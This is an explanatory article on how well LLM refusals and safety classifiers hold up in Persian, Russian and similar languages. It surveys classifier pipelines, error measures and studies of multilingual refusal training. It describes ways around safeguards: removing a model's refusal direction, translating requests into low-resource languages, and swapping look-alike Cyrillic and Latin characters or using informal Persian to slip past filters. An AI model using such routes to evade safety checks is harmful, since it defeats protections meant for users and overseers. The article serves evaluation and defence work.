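# How well LLM safety classifiers and refusals hold up in Persian, Russian and other mid-resource languages

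## Refusals, safety classifiers and mid-resource languages

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text of their own. Some users ask chatbots for harmful things, such as a phishing message or a batch of fake political comments. Developers guard against such requests in two main ways. They train the model to refuse, either openly or by steering to something harmless. They also run safety classifiers, often called guard models, which are separate models that label a request or an answer safe or unsafe.

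Developers train LLM refusals and safety classifiers mostly on English examples, but people use the same products in Persian, Russian and dozens of other languages. Developers use different data for each, so one can work in a language where the other fails.

### One request, four checks

Suppose a user types a request in everyday Persian for a fake bank text message that asks for card details. A product with all the usual safeguards applies four checks.

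An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, returns a safe or unsafe label and a harm category from a fixed list, according to *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that are prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude. Several can run at once, each checking for one kind of harm. At this stage the classifier has only the user's wording to go on, and a request for "a friendly reminder from the bank, with a link" looks like ordinary office work even if it is meant for phishing. If the request is in Persian, the classifier also has to understand Persian well enough to judge it.

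Some developers split this check in two to save computing. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, the safeguards around OpenAI's GPT-5.6 use a fast classifier to look for cybersecurity or biology content in every conversation, then a slower reasoning model to decide whether a flagged response is allowed. If the fast classifier misses a Persian request, the slower model never checks it, however well that model handles Persian.

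The model then receives the whole conversation, along with any instructions from the company that runs the product, so it can use context that a single message lacks. It normally has no access to what the same user asked under another account. Whether it refuses depends on its training, and users look for ways around that training. A jailbreak is a request worded to get help that the model's developer trained it to refuse.

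An output classifier then checks the answer. It can catch a finished phishing message even when the request looked innocent, but the text doesn't show how the user will use it, and a bank's security trainer might want the same message for a staff course. The check is also hard to time because chatbots display their answers while generating them. NeuralTrust reports that, for two of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity during generation and pause the display while a separate check determines whether to continue.

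The last check comes later and concerns the account more than the message. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a combination of automated systems and human review, and Anthropic describes much the same. Reviewers can find patterns that no single conversation contains, such as four hundred fake messages for different banks, any one of which might be teaching material on its own. TAO Daily's *Anthropic details its AI safety strategy* reports that Anthropic also condenses many conversations into summaries to find coordinated influence campaigns. Accounts can be banned as a result. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals, of which 1,500 succeeded.

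Human review happens too late to stop the first harmful answer. It also requires someone who reads Persian, or a translation accurate enough to judge the answer by. If reviewers start from what the classifiers flag, they will see little Persian text when the classifiers rarely flag it.

### Counting the errors

Anthropic warns its users that its filters can block harmless content and miss harmful content, and the standard measures count these two errors separately. In a hypothetical test, a tester sends 1,000 Persian requests, 200 of them harmful, to an input classifier and, separately, to the model with no classifier.

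| | Classifier flags | Classifier passes | Model refuses | Model gives harmful help | Model answers otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 harmful requests | 140 | 60 | 150 | 30 | 20 |
| 800 harmless requests | 40 | 760 | 24 | 0 | 776 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the classifier passes as safe, here 60 of 200, or 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. A classifier usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it flags an item. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent users. Anthropic can make its filters more sensitive for people who repeatedly break its rules. A threshold that works in English may work badly in Persian if equally harmful Persian text gets lower scores.

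Many papers give only F1, a single figure that combines both kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms) = 280 ÷ (280 + 60 + 40) = 0.74

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and classifiers with very different error rates can have the same F1. A second classifier that caught 180 of the harmful requests and flagged 109 harmless ones would also score 0.74, with a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of almost 14%. F1 also depends on the share of harmful requests in the test set. If the first classifier, with its error rates unchanged, were applied to 10,000 requests of which only 10 were harmful, it would catch 7 and raise about 500 false alarms, and its F1 would drop to about 0.03. F1 scores in different languages are therefore comparable only when the test sets have the same make-up.

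The usual measure for the model is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer. In the table, this is 30 of 200, or 15%. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, here 24 of 800, or 3%. Testers try to provoke it with harmless questions that look dangerous. *Qorǵau* (Goloburda, Laiyk and colleagues, 2025), a safety test in Kazakh and Russian, pairs its risky questions with harmless ones of this kind.

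A low attack success rate does not necessarily mean that the model refused. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) sorted answers by whether the model engaged with the request, refused it, or gave an unclear answer. In Guarani, a South American language, GPT-4 engaged with 16% of the harmful requests and refused only 18%. The remaining two thirds of its answers were unclear, and many of those only identified the language or translated the request. This kind of confusion will stop protecting people once the next model understands Guarani better.

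Separate scores for the classifier and the model do not show how safe the whole system is, because a harmful request succeeds only if the classifier passes it and the model then complies. Suppose the model alone complies with 30 of 200 harmful requests, an attack success rate of 15%, and the classifier blocks 70% of the 200. If the two fail independently, 9 of the 30 get past the classifier, and the rate falls to 4.5%. But if both learned mainly from English and fail on the same Persian slang, all 30 may be among the 60 requests that the classifier passes, and the rate stays at 15%. Testers have to measure how far the two fail together in each language. OpenAI runs its published content tests on the model without system-level safeguards, so the scores do not measure this overlap.

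Grading also adds errors. To evaluate GPT-5, OpenAI used test sets in multiple languages and had language models, known as judge models, grade the answers. A judge model's accuracy in grading Persian answers is limited by how well it understands Persian.

### What "mid-resource" means

The usual ranking of languages by data comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020). They counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues, regardless of each dataset's size, used Wikipedia pages as a measure of unlabelled text, and sorted languages into six classes. Class 0 has 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind, and class 5 has seven, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Languages in class 3, such as Ukrainian and Hebrew, have a strong presence online but too few labelled datasets. Russian is in class 4, whose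 languages have about as much unlabelled text as those in class 5 but less labelled data.

Later authors reduced the six classes to three levels. *Aya Dataset* (2024), a multilingual collection of training examples, treats classes 0 to 2 as low-resource, class 3 as mid-resource and classes 4 and 5 as high-resource. Under this scheme Persian and Russian are both high-resource, but Tajik, a close variant of Persian, counts as low-resource.

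Other researchers label the same languages differently. *Building Better* (2024), a survey of people who build language resources, lists Persian and Russian under "Mid- to Low-resource Languages". *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint test by government AI safety institutes, calls Persian "a low-resource language in computational linguistics". Goloburda and colleagues treat Russian as the well-resourced language in their Russian-Kazakh pair because it has several evaluation datasets and Kazakh has few.

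Part of the conflict comes from the point of comparison, since Persian has more resources than Tajik but fewer than English. The rest comes from using one word for several kinds of data. For safety, it is useful to call a language mid-resource if it has a lot of text online but far less safety data, fewer tests and fewer tools than English. Persian and Russian both fit this definition, although neither is in the middle class of the 2020 ranking.

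Web text in Persian and Russian is certainly available. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers widely use for training, runs an automatic language detector over its pages and publishes the share of each main language. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that Persian had 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, slightly more than Arabic at 0.65%, while English had 40.6%. That puts Persian among the top twenty languages. Russian is the second most common language in the archive, with 6.5% of pages according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). The gap between Russian and Persian is smaller when counting websites instead of pages. Russian has 3.5% of websites in W3Techs' *Usage of Russian as content language broken down by structured data formats* (2026), and Persian has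 0.9% in the same company's survey.

### Why text does not bring safety data with it

Even a billion words of Persian blogs would not supply safety data, because people have to create it deliberately. Someone has to collect or write harmful requests in each language, obtain answers to them, and have people judge those answers against a written policy. Refusal training also uses preference data, which records the answers that people consider better.

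Mortazavi and colleagues show that the amount of labelled data in Persian is only loosely related to the amount of Persian text on the web. They divided the size of a Persian dataset by that of an English one for the same task, then divided the result by the ratio of Persian to English pages in Common Crawl, which is 0.017. A value of 1 means that Persian has as much labelled data as its share of the web would suggest. The value is 197 for marking names in news articles and 0.6 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Mortazavi and colleagues warn that the first figure overstates how well Persian is supplied, because the comparison uses one well-known English dataset and English has many more. Still, the spread shows that labelled data is concentrated in the tasks researchers happened to work on. Mortazavi and colleagues give no such value for safety. They describe Persian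 instruction and preference data as poorly documented, and list safety judgments among the kinds of data whose shortage becomes more pressing as models improve.

Russian has a similar mismatch on a larger scale. It accounts for about 0.5% of dataset volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI datasets, compared with 57% for English. Russian's share of web pages is thirteen times its share of dataset volume. These figures are rough because uploaders choose the language tags themselves and often leave them out.

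Developers do not even train on languages in proportion to the text available. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, had open models generate 100,000 random passages each and used the mix of languages to estimate the mix in the training data. English made up a much larger share of the estimated training data than of Common Crawl. This imbalance also affects ordinary ability. On school mathematics problems, the model Qwen3-32B scored 95.6% in English and 86.4% in Russian.

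Developers commonly use translation to make up for the shortage. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a safety classifier for 46 languages, started with a full set of harmful and matching harmless examples written in English. Language models then translated examples into the other languages, including Persian and Russian. This method produces many examples quickly, but the Persian ones start from what an English-language project considered harmful.

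### Persian and Russian

More than 60 million people speak Persian as their first language, and it is the official language of Iran. Its alphabet is close to the Arabic one, though the two languages are unrelated. Several features of written Persian are difficult for software to handle. Some letters have Arabic and Persian forms that look almost alike but are encoded as different characters, so a blocklist with one form will miss the other unless the software converts them first. Many words contain an invisible character that separates their parts, and people who type casually leave it out or use a space instead. Writers also omit short vowels, so readers need context to know whether the letters k-r-m stand for *kerm* (worm), *kerem* (cream) or *karam* (generosity).

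Formal and informal Persian differ in pronouns, vocabulary and spelling. "I go" is *miravam* in a newspaper and *miram* in a chat. On social media, some people write Persian in Latin letters or mix it with English. Vij and colleagues translated their test requests into formal Persian and note that native speakers may well write to a chatbot informally. A classifier can therefore do well on a formal test and still miss the bank message above.

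Dari, in Afghanistan, and Tajik, in Tajikistan, are close variants of Iranian Persian. *TyDi QA-WANA* (2025), a question-answering test, treats Iranian Persian and Tajik as mutually intelligible. But Tajik is written in Cyrillic, so almost none of the character sequences a program learned from Persian script appear in Tajik text. Mortazavi and colleagues caution against adding up the speakers of all three when the data comes mostly from Iran.

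Russian has fewer of these difficulties. It uses Cyrillic and writes its vowels, but several Cyrillic letters look identical to Latin ones, so a user can hide a word from a simple filter by swapping characters.

Russian is used in more than one country. In Kazakhstan, different ethnic groups use it to communicate with each other, and people use it in business, government and education, often mixing it with Kazakh in a single sentence. What counts as dangerous or inflammatory also differs between Kazakhstan and Russia. Goloburda and colleagues therefore wrote separate questions about each country, covering politics, disputed history and law, and included both sets in their Russian test.

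## How refusal training in English carries over to other languages

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned to predict text in many languages. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they show the model requests with the answers they want and adjust it to make such answers more likely. For a harmful request, that answer is a refusal. They also include helpful answers, because a model that sees too many refusals starts declining harmless requests too. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) gave refusals about a tenth of the weight in their training mix. Harmless requests, many worded like the harmful ones, made up about a sixth, and ordinary instructions made up the rest.

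Preference training usually follows, using pairs of answers to the same request, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The better answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful response if it is harmless, so DPO can also reduce over-refusal.

Refusal training in English affects other languages because the same network processes them all. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) cites earlier research showing that models often represent the same content similarly across languages, and often use English as an intermediate step. If a request for a phishing message produces similar internal activity in English and in Russian, training the model to refuse the English request will also make it more likely to refuse the Russian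 one.

This effect has limits. A model may refuse a request in English but answer it after translation, especially into a language with little data. Neuwinger and colleagues cite several older papers for this finding, including Shen and colleagues' *The Language Barrier* (2024).

### The refusal direction

As a model reads a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Such a list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction in this space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To find it, researchers run a set of harmful requests *H* and a set of harmless requests *B* through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract:

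r = (1/|H|) Σ x(t) over all t in H − (1/|B|) Σ x(t) over all t in B

Here x(t) is the activations that request t produces at a chosen layer and position in the text, and |H| and |B| are the numbers of requests in each set. Subtracting cancels what the sets share, such as their language, so the vector r mostly reflects the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

To test whether the direction r affects refusal, researchers remove the part of the activations that points along r while the model answers. When Arditi and colleagues did this to models that normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, the models largely stopped refusing. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions.

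Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 14 languages, including Russian but not Persian. They translated English requests with Google Translate, and translated the answers back into English for a classifier to grade. Before any intervention, the models failed to refuse the following shares of 572 harmful requests per language:

| | English | Russian | Arabic | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
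| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.1% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 9.6% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 0.4% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Removing the English vector made the models comply far more often in every language. Removing vectors computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests also raised compliance to nearly 90% or more in the languages where the models had normally refused. When Wang and colleagues added the English vector to Gemma, it refused every harmful request in most languages, but still complied with 28% of those in Yoruba. These models therefore seem to use the same refusal mechanism across many languages. Because the experiment used finished commercial models, it does not show how much of that mechanism came from English training.

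Even if the refusal mechanism is shared across languages, Llama refuses much less in Korean than in English. Wang and colleagues say this is because the model is worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in other languages. Harmful and harmless requests form clearly separate groups of activations in English, but the groups lie closer together in other languages, and the harmful requests that got through always fell between them. Llama can refuse in Korean, but the signal that should trigger the refusal is often too weak.

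Wang and colleagues' measure of how cleanly a model separates harmful from harmless requests only partly supports this. In Llama, English scored 0.50 and German 0.22, where higher means cleaner separation. But Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, although Llama refused almost all harmful requests in German and very few in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the harmful Yoruba requests forming a compact group that still overlaps with the harmless ones. The scores support the original explanation better in Gemma, where Yoruba scored lowest of the five languages measured.

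In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended the test to Tajik, Belarusian and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia. Qwen2.5-14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the vector computed from English requests lowered the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 43% in Tajik. A vector computed from Tajik requests had no effect in Tajik, presumably because the model hardly distinguished harmful from harmless requests in that language.

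The 92% overstates the danger, because Ivanova counted every answer that was not a refusal as compliance, including confused ones. She also measured harmful answers in Belarusian, where they came to 16%. She tested a single model and used machine translation, which she checked through her knowledge of Persian, Russian and Turkish. Still, the model had almost no protection in Tajik, a close variant of Persian. Ivanova did not test Persian itself, so the cause could be the Cyrillic script, the small amount of Tajik text, or both.

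### Safety features and language identity

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the idea of a shared mechanism. They studied the three models in the table above in eight languages, including Russian and Hindi but not Persian. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into a few active "features" out of many thousands. They asked the models risky questions about technology and had judge models label the answers. For each language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a safe one, and the five that best identified the language.

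At one late layer of Llama, the five English harm features and the five Hindi ones had none in common, and their directions were almost unrelated, with a similarity of 0.02 on a scale where 1 means identical. English was the most isolated language in all three models. Russian was much less isolated, at least in Qwen, where the harm features for Russian and Arabic had an average similarity of 0.68 in the late layers.

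In the late layers of Llama and Qwen, harm features were also close to the features that identify the language. Upadhyaya and Sikdar call this entanglement, and it makes harm features harder to suppress without affecting the output language. When they suppressed the Hindi harm features in Llama, harmful answers fell from 27% to 8%, but the model also wrote much less of its output in Hindi. In Gemma, where the two kinds of feature were mostly separate, the same step left the Hindi intact but reduced harmful answers only from 10.9% to 7.5%.

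The results of the two teams do not really conflict, because they measured different things:

- **Requests or answers.** Wang and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used risky questions throughout and compared those that got a harmful answer with those that did not.
- **One average or five features.** The refusal direction averages over all activity at one point in the model. Languages can share that average even if their five best predictors of a harmful answer differ.
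- **Middle or late layers.** In Llama, which has 32 layers, the refusal directions of different languages were most alike around layer 12. The English-Hindi comparison comes from layer 25. Upadhyaya and Sikdar themselves found that languages shared the most safety features in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma.

The vectors from German, Chinese and Thai also removed refusals across languages in Llama and Qwen, the two models where safety and language are most strongly entangled. This counts against Upadhyaya and Sikdar's argument that refusal stops being universal in such models. A more cautious reading is that languages share the means of refusing but differ in the conditions under which a harmful answer gets through. A developer who fixes those conditions for English cannot assume that the fix also works in Hindi.

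### Training in English only, or in several languages

The most direct evidence on English-only training comes from *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages. Each item has a harmful request, a refusal as the better answer and a compliant response as the worse one. Language models generated the items, and two safety classifiers filtered them.

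Krasnodębska and colleagues started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had removed using the refusal direction. They trained these models with DPO on different sets of languages, then tested them on 1,400 new requests per language. The table gives average attack success rates. The lower-resource group, as they define it, is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

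| Training data | 8B, all 12 languages | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, all 12 languages | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 59.4% | 59.0% | 67.9% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.1% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| All 12 languages | 3.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

English-only training accounted for most of the reduction in attack success rates in both models. In the larger model, however, attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages. Language family does not explain these gaps, because Polish and Czech are also Slavic and their rates after English-only training were much lower, at 2.1% and 3.2%.

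The smaller, 8B model shows no such benefit. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' table, training in all 12 languages gave this model the highest rate of the four training sets, although they write that it gave the lowest rates for both sizes. They also trained the 8B model on each language separately, and English carried over better than the small languages did. After training only in Latvian, the model still gave harmful answers to 35% of the English requests, compared with 6% of the Latvian requests after training only in English.

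Two features of the design make the results hard to generalise. The 12-language set had 34,668 items and the English set 2,889, so the model trained on 12 languages may have gained from more data as well as from more languages. Removing the refusals also left the rest of Meta's training in place, so a small English dataset may have restored protections that the model once had in Czech or Polish, which is easier than creating them from nothing.

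The training hardly changed general ability as measured by Global MMLU, a multilingual set of multiple-choice exam questions. The 8B model scored 52.4% before the training, 52.4% after English-only training and 52.0% after training in all 12 languages. The 70B model scored 73.0%, 72.9% and 72.7%. Global MMLU does not test writing, though, and the 70B model got worse at short writing tasks in the lower-resource languages. A judge model rated how well its answers did what was asked on a scale of 1 to 5, and the rating fell from 4.2 to 3.5 after English-only training and to 3.3 after training in all 12 languages.

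English-only training also reduced the share of Slovak requests that the 8B model answered in Slovak from 74% to 23%. A refusal in another language counts as safe in the test, but it is a poor answer for a user who cannot read it. The 70B model almost always answered in the user's language.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also supports adding languages to the training. In its experiments with two models and two tests, training on high-resource languages alone did worse than training that included other languages. Qwen3-8B trained only on high-resource languages still gave harmful answers to 23.4% of the requests in MultiJail, a multilingual jailbreak test.

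### What to expect in Persian and Russian

No model in these experiments was given refusal training only in English and then tested in Persian or Russian. The controlled comparison did not include either language, and the tests in Persian and Russian used models that were trained differently.

| Study | Russian | Persian | Compared English-only with multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
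| Ivanova | No (Belarusian) | No (Tajik) | No |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Yes | No | No |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | No | No | Yes |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |

Neuwinger and colleagues provide the only Persian figures. They trained existing chat models on refusals and harmless requests in 44 languages, including both Persian and Russian. Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, so the team first replaced the harmful words with neutral placeholders, translated the rest, and filled the gaps in the new language. Attack success rates on a separate set of translated requests fell sharply:

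| | Persian before | Persian after | Russian before | Russian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 8.5% | 0.5% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 31.7% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 1.3% |

The training also helped in 16 languages that it did not include. Llama's average in these fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, about the same as in the languages it had trained on. A developer may therefore not need refusal data in every language, though this does not show that English alone would be enough. But the training also lowered Llama's score on school mathematics problems from 84.0% to 68.5% and raised Olmo's over-refusal outside English from 2.7% to 19.8%.

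English-only refusal training will probably prevent most harmful answers in Russian. Models have plenty of Russian text to learn from, the three models that Wang and colleagues tested refused over 90% of harmful Russian requests, and English-only training worked well in Polish and Czech. It is less certain to work in Persian. Before the multilingual training, Olmo and Llama gave harmful answers about twice as often in Persian as in Russian, while Apertus did equally well in both.

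A model's English score is a poor guide to how often it still gives harmful answers in Persian or Russian. On a second test set, Olmo gave harmful answers to 2.2% of requests in English and to an average of 15.1% in the other languages, while some models fail more often in English. A developer who trains only in English would need to test Persian and Russian separately to know how well the refusals carried over.

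## How safety classifiers are built for many languages

Most labelled safety examples are in English. Developers can extend a classifier to other languages in three ways: translate the English examples, train on a few languages and rely on the model to generalize to others, or create new examples in each language.

### Translating English training data

PolyGuard, an open classifier for 17 languages, is one of the largest projects based on translation. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025) reports that PolyGuard's training set has 1.9 million examples. Some come from real conversations in those languages, and the rest are machine translations that people checked. PolyGuard covers Russian but not Persian.

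Translation changes the language of an example but leaves its cultural setting as it was. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, tried to adapt the setting too. Their team at NVIDIA started with an English safety dataset and processed it in four steps:

1. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture. A question about how to rob a house applies anywhere, but a request for jokes about Jews may not.
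2. A second model rewrote the culture-specific examples for each target region, still in English. In the Indian version, the jokes were about Sardars, a name for Sikh men. Four models then labelled each rewritten example, and the team kept it only if the majority label matched the original.
3. Google Translate translated the examples into the target language.
4. The team translated them back into English and had an English classifier label them again. They dropped examples whose label had changed, and those that another model rated as poor translations.

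This produced 386,661 examples in English and eight other languages, including some added jailbreaks. The team used them to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B as a classifier, then compared it with older classifiers. The table shows F1 scores for classifying requests in the team's own test set. The last column gives the average score across the eight non-English languages.

| Classifier | English | Arabic | Hindi | Thai | Non-English average |
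|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (NVIDIA, trained in English) | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B (Meta) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B (IBM), reasoning off | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
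| CultureGuard, final version | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The two classifiers trained on many languages do almost as well in other languages as in English. The older ones score 0.05 to 0.25 lower outside English. The Llama Guard models' scores drop little, partly because they are already low in English, so a small drop doesn't always mean that a classifier works well in other languages.

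Translation accounts for most of CultureGuard's improvement. Average F1 across all the tests rose from 0.64 for the English-trained predecessor to 0.82 with translation alone, and cultural adaptation added only 0.01. GPT-4o, as the judge, rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average, though the adapting model sometimes changed only surface details or returned the text unchanged. The method also keeps the English dataset's harm categories, so it can miss harms specific to Iran or Russia.

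The comparison in the table is biased towards CultureGuard, because the same process produced its training and test data. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 0.85 and CultureGuard scored 0.79 on PolyGuardPrompts, which is PolyGuard's own test set.

F1 can also understate large differences in miss rate. On Aya Red-teaming, a set of harmful requests, CultureGuard's English-trained predecessor had an F1 of 0.90 in English, where it missed 19% of requests, and 0.44 in Arabic, where it missed 72%. CultureGuard missed 10% in English and 6% in Arabic.

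On XSafety, another multilingual test, CultureGuard missed 19% of harmful items in English and 50% to 53% in each of the other six languages, but these rates may not be comparable. The published scores imply that the classifiers raised some false alarms in English and none in the other languages. The most likely reason is that the non-English sets counted every item as harmful and the English set did not.

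### Translating harmless examples too

A classifier trained only on translated harmful examples can learn to treat a foreign script itself as a sign of harm. An early version of *HaloGuard 1.0* rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Its developer, Astroware, then translated harmless examples as well.

The English examples came from a written policy covering 2,940 narrow topics. Each pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that shares much of its vocabulary. A request for help with arson, for example, might be paired with a question about how investigators detect it. Different models then translated the pairs into different languages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B translated them into Persian, and xAI's Grok 4.20 translated them into Russian. The models were instructed to identify the tone of each request first and keep it, because models tend to turn slang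 into formal prose.

Several things went wrong in translation:

- **Refusals.** Some models refused to translate harmful requests. One refusal in Swahili got past an English keyword filter and into the data as a harmless example. The developers replaced the filter with one that compares meaning across languages.
- **Repetition.** More than 27% of one model's Yoruba output consisted of repeated words.
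- **Faulty checking.** A second model checked whether harmful requests had kept their intent. In a trial in Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that a manual review found accurate, so the developers turned the check off for several African languages.

The developers also left the role-play stories and false claims of authority that people use in jailbreaks untranslated, so these exist only in the English data. No translated example mixes languages, and the Hindi instructions exclude Hindi written in Latin letters. If the Persian instructions had a similar rule, HaloGuard was not trained on the Latin-letter Persian that some people use on social media.

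The developers tested two sizes of HaloGuard on the requests in PolyGuardPrompts:

| | False alarm rate, 0.8B | Miss rate, 0.8B | False alarm rate, 4B | Miss rate, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Ten European languages, including Russian | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
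| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The developers label the last three rows "Arabic-script", "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but PolyGuardPrompts has only one language from each group. The Arabic-script row therefore includes no Persian, even though HaloGuard was trained on Persian.

The developers also say that false alarm rates outside English are several times the English rate, but the English figure they use, 4.3%, comes from a different collection of tests. On PolyGuardPrompts itself, the European group had fewer false alarms than English. Hindi and Thai did have much higher rates. The developers attribute this to the small share of harmful examples in the training data, 28.7% for Indic languages and 30.1% for Southeast Asian ones. But by their own figures, the share was even smaller for the European languages (26.7%) and for Chinese, Japanese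 and Korean (25.4%), which did far better, so the cause is still unclear.

### Training on a few languages

CREST is a small classifier that Bansal and Mishra trained on 13 languages and present as usable in 100. It builds on XLM-R, an older model that was trained on text in 100 languages and turns each piece of text into a list of numbers.

To choose the training languages, Bansal and Mishra translated the same set of harmful requests into all 100 languages. They averaged the numbers XLM-R produced for each sentence, then averaged over all sentences in a language:

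μ = (1/N) Σ e(i), over sentences i = 1 to N

Here e(i) is the list for sentence i, N is the number of sentences, and μ is the list that represents the language. A clustering program sorted the 100 lists into eight groups. Bansal and Mishra picked one or two widely used languages from most groups and three from the group that includes Russian. They translated an English safety dataset into those languages and trained XLM-R to label each request safe or unsafe.

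CREST is trained on 13 languages, including Russian. It groups Persian with Arabic, Turkish, Hebrew, Georgian and others, but Arabic is the only language in that group with training data. CREST's coverage of Persian therefore depends on what it learned from Arabic, an unrelated language with a similar alphabet. Tajik is not in any of the groups.

Bansal and Mishra's tables of scores by language include neither Persian nor Russian. Persian's closest relative in the tables is Pashto, which is in the same group and also had no training data. The first row below gives the average F1 of the larger version of CREST over six tests. Four of these contain only harmful requests, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. The second row gives the average for the other two, which also contain harmless requests.

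| | English | Pashto | Georgian | Thai | Icelandic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tests | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Two tests with harmless requests | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The classifier still works in languages it was not trained on, but the loss is larger when the test can record false alarms.

Other experiments suggest that training a classifier in a related language can work as well as training it in the target language, at least on translated text. A classifier trained only in Hindi scored 0.86 in Sindhi, the same as one trained in Sindhi. The choice of training language mattered more for Indian languages, where training in Hindi gave 0.86 and training in Chinese gave 0.83, than for East and Southeast Asian languages, where Chinese gave 0.86 and Hindi gave 0.85.

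To measure how many training languages are needed, Joshi and colleagues also trained versions of CultureGuard on two to twelve languages and tested each in 17. On the requests in PolyGuardPrompts, average F1 rose from 0.71 with English and Hindi to 0.79 after adding Arabic and Japanese, then barely changed as more languages were added. The test languages included Russian, which none of the versions were trained on, but the paper gives no separate Russian score.

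These tests mostly use translated English requests, so they show whether a classifier recognises a familiar harm in a new language. Harms tied to a particular culture are harder to detect. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a set of culturally specific harmful questions, the larger CREST had an F1 score of 0.57, which means it missed 60% of the questions, since none of them are harmless. The smaller CREST missed 47% and PolyGuard-Qwen 39%. A classifier that learned to handle Persian from Arabic examples may recognise a phishing message but miss an insult that only Iranians would understand.

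### Writing examples from local rules

Developers can avoid translation by writing examples in each language from the start. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this using 17 laws, draft laws and policy documents on AI. These cover 13 language settings, counting French in France and French in Canada separately. They do not cover Russian or Persian.

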